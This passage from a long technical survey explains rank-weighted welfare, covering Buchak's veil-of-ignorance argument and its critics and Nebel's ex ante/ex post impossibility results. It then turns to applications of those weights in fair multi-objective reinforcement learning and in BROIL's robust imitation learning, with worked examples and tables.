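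The distinction between a default and a person's own attitude also helps Buchak answer Rawls's objection that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. In Buchak's view, individuals may take more risks with their own lives than the default allows, but nobody may impose the equivalent trade-off on other people. This fits an experiment in which Erik Nord asked people to evaluate distributions of health. Participants counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, but most were much less cautious about risks to themselves.

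The shoulder case supports some caution on behalf of strangers but is weaker evidence for a precise set of weights. Buchak admits that nobody can draw a sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable risk attitudes, and accepts that a milder default would lead to milder weights. Buchak also reports that Quiggin considered and rejected a similar argument, seeing no reason for risky and social choices to have the same weights. Quiggin interpreted the weights as mistaken beliefs about probability, which would have no place in ethics. Buchak's argument therefore also needs the claim that weighting by rank is rational.

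### Unequal or unknown chances

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the second premise. To calculate REU, people behind the veil must know how many people each policy will put in each social class. The choice of policy can depend on these numbers. If only 2% of people had a welfare of 1 under Policy X, and the other 18% moved up to 4, X would be worth 4.06 and would beat Y. Maximin needs much less information, since it compares only the worst-off positions.

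Rawls asked how a society's basic institutions should distribute rights, opportunities and income. Weithman doubts that anyone could know the class sizes in advance for that question, because they would depend on factors such as what wages people demand for necessary jobs, how they value leisure and how much they envy each other.

In a 2023 article, Buchak imagines that we could discover general principles of human behavior that predict the class sizes. Knowing the sizes would not tempt anyone to favor their own interests, so Buchak sees no reason to hide them. Weithman replies that these regularities would hold only under particular cultural, economic and technological conditions. People who relied on them would be choosing principles of justice that take those conditions for granted, and could not use those principles to judge whether the conditions are just. Weithman also cites Philippe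 Mongin for an argument that people behind the veil can treat everyone equally without assigning equal probabilities.

These objections are strongest for the design of a whole society. Weithman allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. In the three-person table, each option's distribution is already known, so no one needs to predict class sizes.

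Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, instead asks what happens if people behind the veil have some idea of their chances but are unsure of them. In a simpler version of Ellsberg's urns, one coin is known to be fair and the other has either two heads or two tails, and many people would rather bet on the first. Stefánsson regards this preference as aversion to risk about the chances themselves, since the chance of winning is certainly one half with the first coin but either 0 or 1 with the second. If people behind the veil must have the most cautious reasonable attitude, as Buchak's fourth premise requires, they should dislike unknown chances too.

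REU cannot represent this attitude, so Stefánsson uses a theory in which the value of an outcome can depend on the chances that produced it. Behind the veil, the chance of belonging to a social group corresponds to the group's share of the population, so the value of belonging to it can depend on the whole distribution. For example, belonging to a well-off group might be worth 9 on its own, and belonging to a worse-off group 4. In a society divided equally between the two groups, these values might fall to 3 and 2, so the society would be worth 2.5 instead of 6.5, the average of 9 and 4.

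The result is a form of egalitarianism. Stefánsson proves that if an outcome's value does not depend on its chances, people must be indifferent between the two coins. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism would follow only under that condition, so anyone who allows people behind the veil to dislike unknown chances cannot derive either theory from their choices. But the result does not specify whether each person's contribution depends on ranks, on the gaps between people, or on both.

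A different model of unknown chances gives rank weights again. Suppose people behind the veil know only that they have at least a 0.2 chance of being any given person in the table, and at least a 0.5 chance of being one of any two. If they evaluate each option using the least favorable chances in this range, the earlier result about ranges of credences gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This doesn't require Buchak's assumption of equal chances, but the range must treat everyone alike. Stefánsson suggests one could conclude that the veil argument is too sensitive to modelling choices to settle the matter.

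### Combining people and states in different orders

So far we have assumed that the distribution each option would produce is known. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner has to combine welfare across both people and states of the world. A utilitarian who maximizes expected utility can do this in either order, because the average of people's expected welfare equals the expected average, but with rank weights the order can change which option the planner chooses.

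Harsanyi used a related problem to argue for utilitarianism. His aggregation theorem applies when individuals and society all maximize expected utility. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, its preferences have to be utilitarian. Nebel illustrates how Gini welfare can conflict with this requirement, using two people and two equally likely states. The first prospect gives both people 3 in either state. The second gives one person 8 and the other 0, and the state determines who gets the 8. With Gini weights of 3/4 for the worse-off person and 1/4 for the better-off, the second prospect is worth 2 in either state and the first is worth 3, so the first is better in both states. But each person has an expected welfare of 4 under the second and 3 under the first, so both prefer the second.

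The conflict disappears if people also use Gini weights for their own risks, because each then values the second prospect at 2. But Nebel uses an example with two people, Cat and Dan, to show that even a society of REU maximizers cannot use rank weights without difficulty. Prospects C to F in the table below are Nebel's and are unrelated to option C. The states are equally likely, and each pair of numbers gives Cat's welfare first.

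| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | Gini welfare in each state | REU for Cat and Dan | People first | States first | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

One method, which philosophers call ex post, combines people first. The planner calculates the Gini welfare of the distribution in each state, then the REU of the two results. D has welfare of 29 or 39, so its value is 3/4 × 29 + 1/4 × 39 = 31.5. C has welfare of 32 in both states, so the planner chooses C. But Cat and Dan both prefer D, by 39 to 38 and by 29 to 26. Their preference does not depend on their attitude to risk, because Cat gets 32 or 60 under D and 32 or 56 under C, while Dan gets 28 or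 32 under D and 24 or 32 under C. The planner is avoiding a risk to society's total that neither of them faces.

The ex ante method combines states first. The planner calculates each person's REU and applies Gini weights to the results. This respects unanimous preferences and ranks D above C, but it also ranks E above D, by 32 to 31.5, even though D gives a better distribution than E whichever state occurs. In state 1, D provides welfare levels of 32 and 28, while E provides 32 and 24, although to different people. In state 2, Cat is better off under D than under E, and Dan is equally well off.

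Nebel adds that this planner would have a reason to avoid free information. Suppose a napkin has the true state written on its underside. A planner who read it would choose D in either case, so reading it amounts to choosing D. The planner ranks E above D, so by the planner's own standards it would be better not to look.

Buchak's people behind the veil have no reason to use either order. They face four equally likely possibilities: being Cat or Dan in state 1, and being Cat or Dan in state 2. They would apply REU to all four at once, with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. This ranks D first, but it also ranks F above both C and E. The method therefore has the defects of both of the others, since C gives a better distribution than F in each state, 32 against 31, and both Cat and Dan prefer E to F, 32 against 31.

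Choosing a different method would not avoid these failures altogether. Nebel proves that no non-separable welfare function can both respect unanimous preferences and always favor a prospect that gives a better distribution in every state. The earlier four-person example shows why. Suppose two states are equally likely.

- The first prospect gives the four people 32, 32, 32 and 32 in state 1, and 16, 64, 80 and 80 in state 2. The Gini values are 32 and 47.
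- The second gives them 16, 64, 32 and 32 in state 1, and 32, 32, 80 and 80 in state 2. The Gini values are 27 and 44.

The first prospect is better in both states, but each person has the same chances of the same welfare levels under either prospect. For example, the first person has an even chance of 32 or 16 in both. If we add one point to everyone's welfare in the second prospect, all four people prefer it, although its Gini values, now 28 and 45, are still lower than the first prospect's in both states. A planner must either overrule all four people or choose a prospect that is certain to produce a worse distribution. This conflict arises even if the individuals maximize ordinary expected utility.

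Economists have looked for weaker assumptions that would avoid such conflicts. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reports that Zuber found it difficult to respect unanimous preferences even after greatly weakening the independence condition behind expected utility. It proves another impossibility result for a more general class of preferences.

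A planner who knows each option's distribution can still use falling weights, because all three methods give the same answer when there is only one state, and the case for efficiency, impartiality and the transfer principle does not depend on the veil. There is no agreed method for risky prospects, and the choice depends on why the planner accepted falling weights. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can explain why society should sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Buchak cannot easily give that explanation, because Buchak argues that only individuals' interests matter and that a policy must be justifiable to each of them.

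## Training reinforcement learning agents for fairness across several returns

A controller for the traffic lights at a junction affects drivers on every road that meets there. If it minimizes the total waiting time, drivers on a quiet road may wait much longer than the rest. Siddique and colleagues instead score a policy by the generalized Gini welfare of its return vector, which lists the policy's expected total reward for each road. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes

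w₁J₍₁₎(π) + w₂J₍₂₎(π) + … + wₙJ₍ₙ₎(π),

where J₍₁₎ is the lowest of the n expected returns and J₍ₙ₎ the highest. The weights are positive and fall from the worst off to the best off, as the fairness axioms require.

The agent can also randomize between policies, which produces return vectors that none of them has on its own.

### A coin toss between two policies

Suppose two people depend on an agent that has two policies. The first gives a return of 10 to one person and 0 to the other, and the second does the reverse. With a weight of 3/4 on the lower return and 1/4 on the higher, each policy scores 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 10 = 2.5. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, each person has an expected return of 5, and the vector of expected returns, (5, 5), scores 5.

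The coin toss doubles the score, although the total is 10 in every case. An agent with a single reward function never needs to randomize like this, because the expected return of a lottery over policies is the average of their expected returns, which cannot exceed the best of them. But generalized Gini welfare is concave, so the score of an average of return vectors is at least the average of their scores. Here it is higher because the two policies rank the people in opposite orders.

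### The linear program for a known environment

If the designer knows how the environment responds to each action, a linear program can find the best policy. A linear program maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. Siddique and colleagues credit this approach to a 2013 paper by Ogryczak, Perny and Weng.

The main variables are visit counts. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The counts cannot be negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy

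Σₐ x(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there after taking action a in state s. The equation makes the visits to s′ equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. Person i's expected return is then linear in the visit counts:

Jᵢ = Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a),

where Rᵢ is that person's reward function.

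The nonlinear welfare function is the minimum of a set of linear expressions, one for each way of assigning the rank weights to the people. The program can therefore maximize a new variable z, subject to one constraint per expression that keeps z from exceeding it. This requires 24 constraints for four people, but about 21 trillion for 16.

A smaller version uses the running totals of the generalized Lorenz curve. The sum of the k lowest returns equals the highest value that k × t − Σᵢ max(0, t − Jᵢ) can take for any number t. The program gives each k its own variable tₖ and gives each person a shortfall dᵢₖ, which must be at least 0 and at least tₖ − Jᵢ. It then maximizes

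Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) × (k × tₖ − Σᵢ dᵢₖ),

with wₙ₊₁ set to 0. For 16 people, this adds only 272 variables.

In the coin-toss example there is one state and one step, so x₁ and x₂ are simply the probabilities of the two policies, and the returns are 10x₁ and 10x₂. The constraints on z are

z ≤ 7.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ and z ≤ 2.5x₁ + 7.5x₂.

Adding them gives 2z ≤ 10, so z cannot exceed 5, and it reaches 5 only when both probabilities are 1/2.

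The designer recovers a policy from the solution by dividing x(s, a) by the total visits to s, which gives the probability of taking action a in s. This policy has no memory, but Siddique and colleagues prove that policies with memory can do no better, provided that the memoryless policy can randomize. Any policy, with or without memory, produces visit counts that satisfy the constraints, and the memoryless policy with the same counts has the same expected returns.

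### Learning in an unknown environment

The linear program needs exact transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms for problems that do not meet both requirements.

The deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action in each state. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimate in the next state. In the version adapted for fairness, the network produces a separate estimate for each person. For each possible next action, the agent adds the vector of discounted estimates to the vector of rewards just received. It uses the sum with the highest Gini welfare as the training target. A network could not learn the welfare score directly in this way, because the welfare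 of a sum of rewards is not generally the sum of their welfares.

This version has two weaknesses. It chooses one action in each state, so it cannot learn to choose randomly between actions. It also picks the best action separately for each possible next state, so it maximizes an average of welfare scores. Because the welfare function is concave, that average is a lower bound on the welfare of the expected returns.

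Policy gradient methods avoid both problems. They calculate how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the return, then adjust the parameters to raise it. When several people each have their own return, the adapted algorithm sorts the current expected returns, gives the largest weight to the lowest, and updates the parameters using the weighted sum of the returns' gradients.

In the coin-toss example, let p be the probability of choosing the first policy, so the returns are 10p and 10(1 − p). If p is 0.2, the first person is worse off, with 2 against 8. Raising p increases the score at a rate of 3/4 × 10 − 1/4 × 10 = 5, so training raises p. When p is above 1/2, the second person is worse off and the rate is −5, so training moves p towards 1/2 from either side.

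Siddique and colleagues applied this to two policy gradient algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). They tested them in three simulations, with rank weights that halve from each rank to the next. One agent managed populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, another controlled the lights at a junction of four roads, and a third divided bandwidth among 16 computers. The adapted algorithms achieved higher Gini welfare than the originals in every simulation, but lower average rewards in the first two. DQN did well with the otters and abalone but fell behind the randomizing algorithms at the junction, where adapted PPO scored highest. These algorithms have since become baselines for newer methods.

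### Averaging before or after measuring welfare

The coin toss scores 5 only if the agent averages the returns before measuring welfare. In any single run, one person gets 10 and the other gets 0, which gives a welfare of 2.5, so the expected welfare is also 2.5. The order matters if another policy gives both people 4, because that policy ranks below the coin toss when the agent averages first and above it when the agent measures welfare first.

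| Policy | Returns in a run | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favor the first person | 10, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coin toss | 10, 0 or 0, 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Equal split | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for maximizing the welfare of expected returns rather than expected welfare, which a 2022 paper by Fan and colleagues maximizes. They object that expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment because the welfare function is not linear. In the table's example, expected welfare ranks the coin toss equal to always favoring the first person, although the coin toss gives both people the same chance.

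The case for expected welfare is that people receive actual returns rather than expected ones. After the coin lands, one person has nothing, and if there is only one run, that person is never compensated. A planner who wants to avoid this should choose the equal split. This is again the choice between the ex ante and ex post methods, so both objectives face the conflicts that Nebel described.

Whether to average returns before computing welfare or to maximize expected welfare depends partly on whether the same people live through many runs. A commuter who crosses a junction hundreds of times a year will get close to the expected return, so averaging first makes sense for traffic lights. If an agent allocates a scarce treatment to patients who each need it once, an average over runs they will never experience matters less to them, and expected welfare is easier to defend.

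The choice also affects whether the agent needs memory. In an example from Siddique, Li and colleagues, an agent has one point left to give to one of two people. So far they have received either 10 and 2 or 2 and 10, and the agent is in the same state in both cases. Suppose the two histories are equally likely and the weights are again 3/4 and 1/4.

- An agent with a memory gives the point to whoever has 2. The final returns are 10 and 3 in one order or the other, so every run has a welfare of 4.75.
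- An agent without a memory can toss a coin. Half the time it helps the person who is behind, and half the time it produces 11 and 2, which is worth 4.25. Its expected welfare is 4.5.

Both agents give each person an expected return of 6.5, so the welfare of expected returns is 6.5. If the agent can randomize, memory improves expected welfare here but not the welfare of expected returns. If the agent can't randomize, memory improves both measures. Without memory, that agent must always help the same person, which gives expected returns of 6 and 7 and a welfare of 6.25.

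The two objectives are easy to confuse. Siddique, Li and colleagues store each person's running total as part of the state and reward the agent at each step for the increase in Gini welfare. Over a run, these increases add up to the welfare of the final totals, so maximizing them maximizes expected welfare. This equals their stated objective only if the people can be ranked in the same order in every run, which is not the case with the coin toss, but they present the two as equivalent.

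### Searching for fair policies with different weights

A designer may not know in advance how steeply the weights should fall. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) train a single network that takes a list of weights as an extra input, so that users can choose the weights later. They start from an algorithm called Envelope, which uses ordinary weighted averages of the returns. Envelope learns the convex coverage set, which contains every policy that is best for at least one fixed set of weights on the objectives. They replace the weighted average with Gini welfare.

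They also claim that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. They argue that this welfare is the minimum of several weighted averages, and that the set contains a best policy for each average. But a policy that is best for one average may not be best for their minimum.

If an agent cannot randomize, the fairest policy may not be the best under any fixed weights. For example, three policies could give two people returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The equal split is the fairest, with a welfare of 4. But if the weights sum to 1, one person has a weight of at least 1/2, and the policy that favors that person has a weighted average return of at least 5. The equal split always averages 4, so it is not in the set of policies that are best for some fixed weights.

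If the agent can randomize, the claim holds for the welfare of expected returns. The coin toss, with expected returns of (5, 5), ties for best when both people have a weight of 1/2, so it belongs to the convex coverage set. The claim still fails for expected welfare, because no lottery between the two unequal policies can raise it above 2.5. A designer who searches only that set should therefore let the agent randomize and accept the welfare of expected returns as the goal.

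Siddique, Li and Cao tested three versions of their algorithm. The first chooses actions from the current state alone, the second also keeps track of past rewards, and the third keeps track of past rewards and also randomizes. To see why past rewards matter, suppose the smaller total gets a weight of 0.8 and the larger 0.2, the first person already has 10, and the second has nothing. The agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If it counts only future rewards, (0, 10) is worth 2 and (5, 5) is worth 5. If it also counts past rewards, they are worth 10 and 7, so the agent should give the second person 10.

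The baselines were Envelope and two other algorithms that learn many policies. None of the three algorithms aims at fairness. The tests covered the otters and abalone, a small grid where the agent gathers gold, gems and less valuable stones, and a shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. The new algorithms had the highest Gini welfare in all three tests, and the version with both memory and randomization did best in the first two. Two of the baselines also had fairly even returns in the grid, but only because they collected little of anything.

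Fairness did not noticeably narrow the range of trade-offs that the algorithms found. Hypervolume, a standard measure of this range, is the size of the region of return vectors that the learned policies can match or beat. In the grid, the third version reached a hypervolume of 2.44 million, compared with 1.75 million for Envelope, the best baseline. In the other two tests, it was also slightly ahead of the best baseline, but by less than the variation between training runs.

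### What fairness costs in total reward

The coin toss does not reduce total reward. Tu and colleagues prove that this is true more generally when many identical participants compete for limited resources, such as taxi drivers competing for passengers. If the participants have the same possible actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and the starting conditions are symmetric across them, some policy maximizes both the average return and Gini welfare.

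1. Take any policy and shuffle the participants' labels at random before following it. Since the participants are identical, the average return does not change, and everyone now has the same expected return.
2. Gini welfare is symmetric and concave, so shuffling cannot lower it.
3. When everyone has the same expected return, Gini welfare equals that return, which is also the average. Among policies that ignore labels, maximizing the average therefore maximizes welfare.

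The proof uses only properties that maximin and a normalized form of Nash welfare share. All of these rules recommend the same policies in this setting, so the designer need not choose between them. Like the coin toss, the result depends on measuring the welfare of expected returns.

Shuffling is essential in practice because an efficient policy may determine only how many taxis go to each zone, not which ones. In a simulation of four zones in midtown Manhattan, Tu and colleagues compared random assignment with a fixed rule that always picks the lowest-numbered taxis. Average income was similar, but Gini welfare was clearly lower under the fixed rule. With 10 taxis and random assignment, the average was 72.2 and Gini welfare was 70.6. The theorem predicts no gap, so the 2% difference is probably due to chance in a limited number of simulated runs.

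Giving everyone an equal share of a resource does not always maximize welfare. In another test, an agent had to decide when to replace worn machines. With five machines and steeply rising costs, the best possible Gini welfare was 13.77, and a learned policy reached 13.28. Replacing the machines in a fixed rotation, which gave each an equal share of the replacements, reached 11.87.

Similarly, giving trips to the lowest-earning drivers first did badly in a larger taxi simulation with 15 zones. The objective was the company's revenue plus the drivers' Gini welfare. With 60 taxis, a policy that learned both prices and dispatching scored 421. A version that learned prices but chose each set of trips without planning ahead scored 354, and the lowest-earners-first rule scored 260. That rule used a fixed high price, so its lower score can't be attributed to trip assignment alone.

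Fairness can reduce total reward when the objectives differ. Siddique, Li and colleagues tested agents that harvest four crops with different values and growth rates. They compared three approaches: training for total reward, training for Gini welfare, and adjusting an agent that had already learned to maximize total reward. For the third, they kept the original policy and trained a second network to predict how much each action would add to Gini welfare. At each step, the agent multiplies the original probability of each action by e^(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The score is the standardized prediction, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Designers can use this method when retraining the whole agent would take too much computation.

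| Algorithm | Training goal | Total reward | Lowest crop's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Total reward | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO | Total reward, then adjusted | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO | Gini welfare | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C | Total reward | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C | Total reward, then adjusted | 695 | 0.02 |
| A2C | Gini welfare | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | Total reward | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN | Total reward, then adjusted | 639 | 0.22 |
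| DQN | Gini welfare | 619 | 0.05 |

Training PPO for Gini welfare raised the lowest crop's reward from almost nothing to 52 but cut the total by 31%. The adjustment barely helped the worst crop, but it increased the total for all three algorithms, which suggests that the original training had not found the policies with the highest total. With weights that halve from each crop to the next, the reported averages imply a Gini welfare of about 47 for the original PPO agent, 59 to 64 for the adjusted agent, and 79 to 87 for the agent trained for fairness. By this measure, the gain from fairness training outweighed the lost reward.

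A2C and DQN got almost nothing from the worst crop even when trained for Gini welfare, so training for a fair objective does not guarantee a fair policy. Training for Gini welfare worked better in the otter and abalone task, where it led agents to keep the less numerous species at higher levels than the other agents did.

Siddique, Li and colleagues also point out that if no return is negative, Gini welfare is at least the smallest weight, wₙ, times the total reward. This bound limits how much total reward the fairest policy can give up.

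1. The fairest policy's average return is at least as high as its Gini welfare, because the weights favor the lower returns.
2. Its Gini welfare is at least as high as that of the policy with the highest total.
3. That policy's Gini welfare is at least wₙ times the highest total.
4. Multiplying the average by n, the fairest policy's total is at least n × wₙ times the highest total.

With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the fairest policy keeps at least half of the highest possible total. With four crops and weights that halve at each rank, it keeps at least 27%. With 16 computers, the same pattern guarantees only 0.02%, because the worst-off computer still gets about half of the weight. The standard Gini weights guarantee 1/n of the total, or about 6% for 16 computers. A designer who copies a weight pattern from a small problem to a large one may therefore let the agent sacrifice far more of the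 total.

### Maximin, Nash welfare and unequal claims

Maximin offers no such guarantee, because its smallest weight is 0. During training, the agent also learns only from the lowest return under maximin, while positive rank weights let it learn from all of them.

Nash welfare responds to every return but requires them all to be positive. This is a problem at the traffic junction, where the rewards are negative waiting times, and for taxi drivers, who lose money when they relocate without a passenger. Rank weights work with negative returns, and the designer can still use a linear program. Nash welfare is still the better choice when the returns are in different units.

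The experiments in these papers provide little direct evidence about which rule works best, because the main comparisons are with agents that maximize total reward, simple heuristics, or algorithms that learn a range of trade-offs, not with agents trained for maximin or Nash welfare. Tu and colleagues do evaluate their taxi policies using the geometric mean, a form of Nash welfare. With 10 taxis it was 72.16, almost equal to the ordinary average of 72.18, as expected when the drivers are identical.

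Choosing between maximin and rank weights is more complicated when people have unequal claims. In *Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling*, Lucet, Benabbou and colleagues (2026) consider countries or agencies that have paid different shares of the cost of a group of satellites, which cannot fulfil every request for an image. They formulate scheduling as an integer program, which requires a known list of requests and involves no learning. They compare several objectives, including a weighted total, weighted maximin, leximin and weighted OWA, as well as two simple scheduling heuristics. Since each schedule has known rewards, the order of averaging does not matter.

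In one example, three users have paid 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the cost, and the rank weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, worst first. One schedule gives the users 10, 5 and 1, and another gives them 1, 5 and 10. OWA scores the two equally because it ignores who gets what. Weighted OWA uses the contributions as an agent would use credences. It scores the schedules at 2.75 and 5.67, and so ranks the second, which favors the largest contributor, higher.

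Weighted maximin divides each user's reward by that user's contribution and then maximizes the lowest result. If the total reward stayed at 16, the best division would be proportional to the contributions, giving the users about 2.67, 5.33 and 8. Weighted OWA scores this division at 5.56, below the 5.67 for rewards of 1, 5 and 10. The smallest contributor has the lowest reward but gets a weight of only 1/4, while the largest contributor gets 1/3, so moving rewards from the largest to the smallest lowers the score.

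A designer who wants proportional shares can divide each reward by the corresponding contribution before applying weighted OWA. The rewards of 1, 5 and 10 then become 6, 15 and 20, which score 14.42. The proportional division becomes 16 for everyone, which scores 16.

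## Rank weights over uncertain reward functions

In the previous section, each return belonged to a person, and every person received theirs. For a robot that learns from demonstrations, each return instead corresponds to a reward function the demonstrator might have had in mind. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, and the robot does not know which one is right. Brown and colleagues developed Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL) for this problem, and it is the clearest early example of applying rank weights to candidate reward functions.

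### How BROIL weights its hypotheses

BROIL needs a credence for each reward function. A standard method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, gives a reward function more credence if the demonstrator's actions would earn high rewards under it. The method draws a few thousand reward functions from the resulting distribution and treats them as equally likely. BROIL then looks for the policy that maximizes

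λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the returns).

Each return is the policy's expected return under one sampled reward function, and CVaR averages the returns over the worst fraction of the samples. The rule is ordinary averaging when λ is 1 and CVaR when λ is 0.

Suppose there are 2,000 samples, the worst fraction is 5% and λ is 0.5. The average gives every sample a weight of 0.5/2,000 = 0.00025. CVaR adds 0.5/100 = 0.005 to each of the 100 samples with the lowest returns, giving each a total weight of 0.00525, 21 times that of any other sample. The weights depend only on a sample's position in the sorted list, so the rule is an OWA rule.

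With a worst fraction a, the ratio is 1 + (1 − λ)/(λa). It falls to about 3 if λ is 0.9 and rises to 181 if λ is 0.1. The rule is also a case of REU, with a risk function whose slope is 0.5 up to a probability of 0.95 and 10.5 after that. No reward function can therefore count for more than 10.5 times its credence.

BROIL applies risk aversion only to uncertainty about which reward function is correct. Under each candidate reward function, it takes the ordinary average over possible runs, so an even chance of 24 or 0 counts as 12.

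### The linear program

In a known environment, a linear program over visit counts can find the best policy, as it can for Gini welfare. CVaR is the highest value that

σ − (1/a) × Σ pᵢ × max(0, σ − Jᵢ)

can take for any number σ, where pᵢ is the credence in reward function i and Jᵢ is the return under it. For example, option A scores 0, 9 and 12 with equal credences. For its worst half, the best choice is σ = 9, which gives 9 − 2 × 1/3 × 9 = 3, the same CVaR as before.

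The program for Gini welfare needs n² + n extra variables for n returns, or about four million for 2,000 reward functions. BROIL's weights take only two values, so it needs one variable σ and 2,000 shortfall variables. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. They avoided value at risk partly because optimizing a policy for it is NP-hard.

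### Absolute return or regret

A designer can apply BROIL to a policy's return or to what Brown and colleagues call baseline regret, the difference between that return and the demonstrator's under the same reward function. Using the difference removes any constant that a reward function adds to every policy's return, which helps when the candidate reward functions have no common zero point.

The choice of target can change which policy ranks first. Suppose the demonstrator scores 10, 6 and 1 under H1, H2 and H3. In the table below, λ is 0.5 and the worst fraction is one third, so each value is half the mean plus half the minimum.

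| Option | Returns | Value | Returns minus demonstrator's | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 0 | 3.5 | 2, 3, −1 | 0.17 |
| B | 3, 9, 7 | 4.67 | −7, 3, 6 | −3.17 |
| C | 4, 5, 4 | 4.17 | −6, −1, 3 | −3.67 |

B is better on absolute return, but A is better on regret. The demonstrator does very well under H1, so B's score of 3 there becomes a loss of 7. A's score of 0 under H3 becomes a loss of only 1, because the demonstrator does almost as badly. The regret target suits a designer who trusts the demonstrator and mainly wants to avoid doing worse than the demonstrator.

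### Machines and red squares

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. The agent had no demonstrations, so it maximized absolute return over 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior distribution, with the worst fraction set to 1%.

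With λ at 1, the agent never replaced parts, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. As λ fell, it began to replace parts some of the time. With λ at 0, it randomized in the second and third states and always replaced parts in the fourth. Brown and colleagues found that a small reduction in average return greatly improved the worst 1%. That tail contains only 20 reward functions, so the cautious policy depends on a small part of the sample.

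In the second test, the agent had to cross a grid of white and red squares to reach an exit. The agent did not know the penalty for each color. A single demonstration stayed on white squares, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. The demonstration did not cover the top right of the grid, from which the shortest route to the exit crossed red squares. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used a worst fraction of 5%.

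| Method | Behavior |
|---|---|
| BROIL, λ = 1 | Takes a shortcut through red |
| BROIL, λ = 0, absolute return | Takes a shortcut through one red square at the far right |
| BROIL, λ = 0, regret | Avoids red completely |
| LPAL, an earlier maximin method | Avoids red, but moves so randomly that it may take a long time to exit |
| Maximum-entropy learning, which ignores risk | Sometimes crosses red and sometimes moves away from the exit |

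The two cautious versions of BROIL favor different routes because one measures bad results by absolute return and the other by regret relative to the demonstrator. Under some of the sampled reward functions, white squares also carry a high penalty and red ones are only slightly worse, so the absolute-return version favors a short route. The white-square penalties matter less for regret because the demonstrator would have incurred them too, and the greatest danger is entering red squares that the demonstrator avoided.

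With the regret target, BROIL had a better combination of average and worst-case results than LPAL or maximum-entropy learning. Brown and colleagues measured these results over the same posterior that BROIL used to choose its policy, so the comparison shows that BROIL finds good compromises among its hypotheses but doesn't test whether those hypotheses were right. Brown and colleagues also warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

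### Learning without a model of the environment

The linear program does not work for continuous movements or an unknown environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with a policy gradient method. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and scores the same runs under every reward function. It finds σ by checking each of the returns, then adjusts the policy. Each reward function's gradient is weighted by its credence times λ + (1 − λ)/a if its return is in the worst fraction, and by its credence times λ otherwise. The agent needs more computation than usual but no extra runs.

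In a navigation task, a robot could reach its goal by crossing a gray area or taking a longer path around it. Crossing was slightly beneficial on average but had a 0.05 probability of an extremely large penalty. The robot went straight through when λ was high, partly avoided the area when λ was 0.45, and almost always went around when λ was low. The policy trained only on the tail (λ = 0) had both a lower average and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, which also gave weight to the average, because training only on the tail was unstable.

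Three other tests compared the method with algorithms that learn from demonstrations. In the first, a robot had to collect trash and stay out of a gray border. It learned from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations, in which time spent in the white interior correlated with the preferred behavior but was not the reason for the preference. An algorithm that maximized the average reward over the posterior assigned about the same value to staying in the interior as to picking up trash, and it collected 1.6 pieces per run. Javed and colleagues' method, with λ at 0.8 and a worst fraction of 5%, collected 8.4. Many of the hypotheses gave the interior a negative value, so the cautious robot could not rely on it for reward.

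In a test with a robot arm, the new method spent about as much time on the target as the averaging algorithm, but it spent 1.7 steps per run in a region of unknown value, compared with 13.5 for the averaging algorithm. In the Atari game Boxing, the new method scored 23.9, while no other algorithm scored above 1.7.

These experiments directly test intermediate rank weights over value hypotheses, and the results are encouraging. But for the trash and Boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ, which favors their method. The reported settings also differ too widely to suggest a default. Each reward function in the tail had 6 times the weight of the others in the trash task, about 24 times in Boxing and about 58 times with the robot arm.

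### Combining reward models for language models

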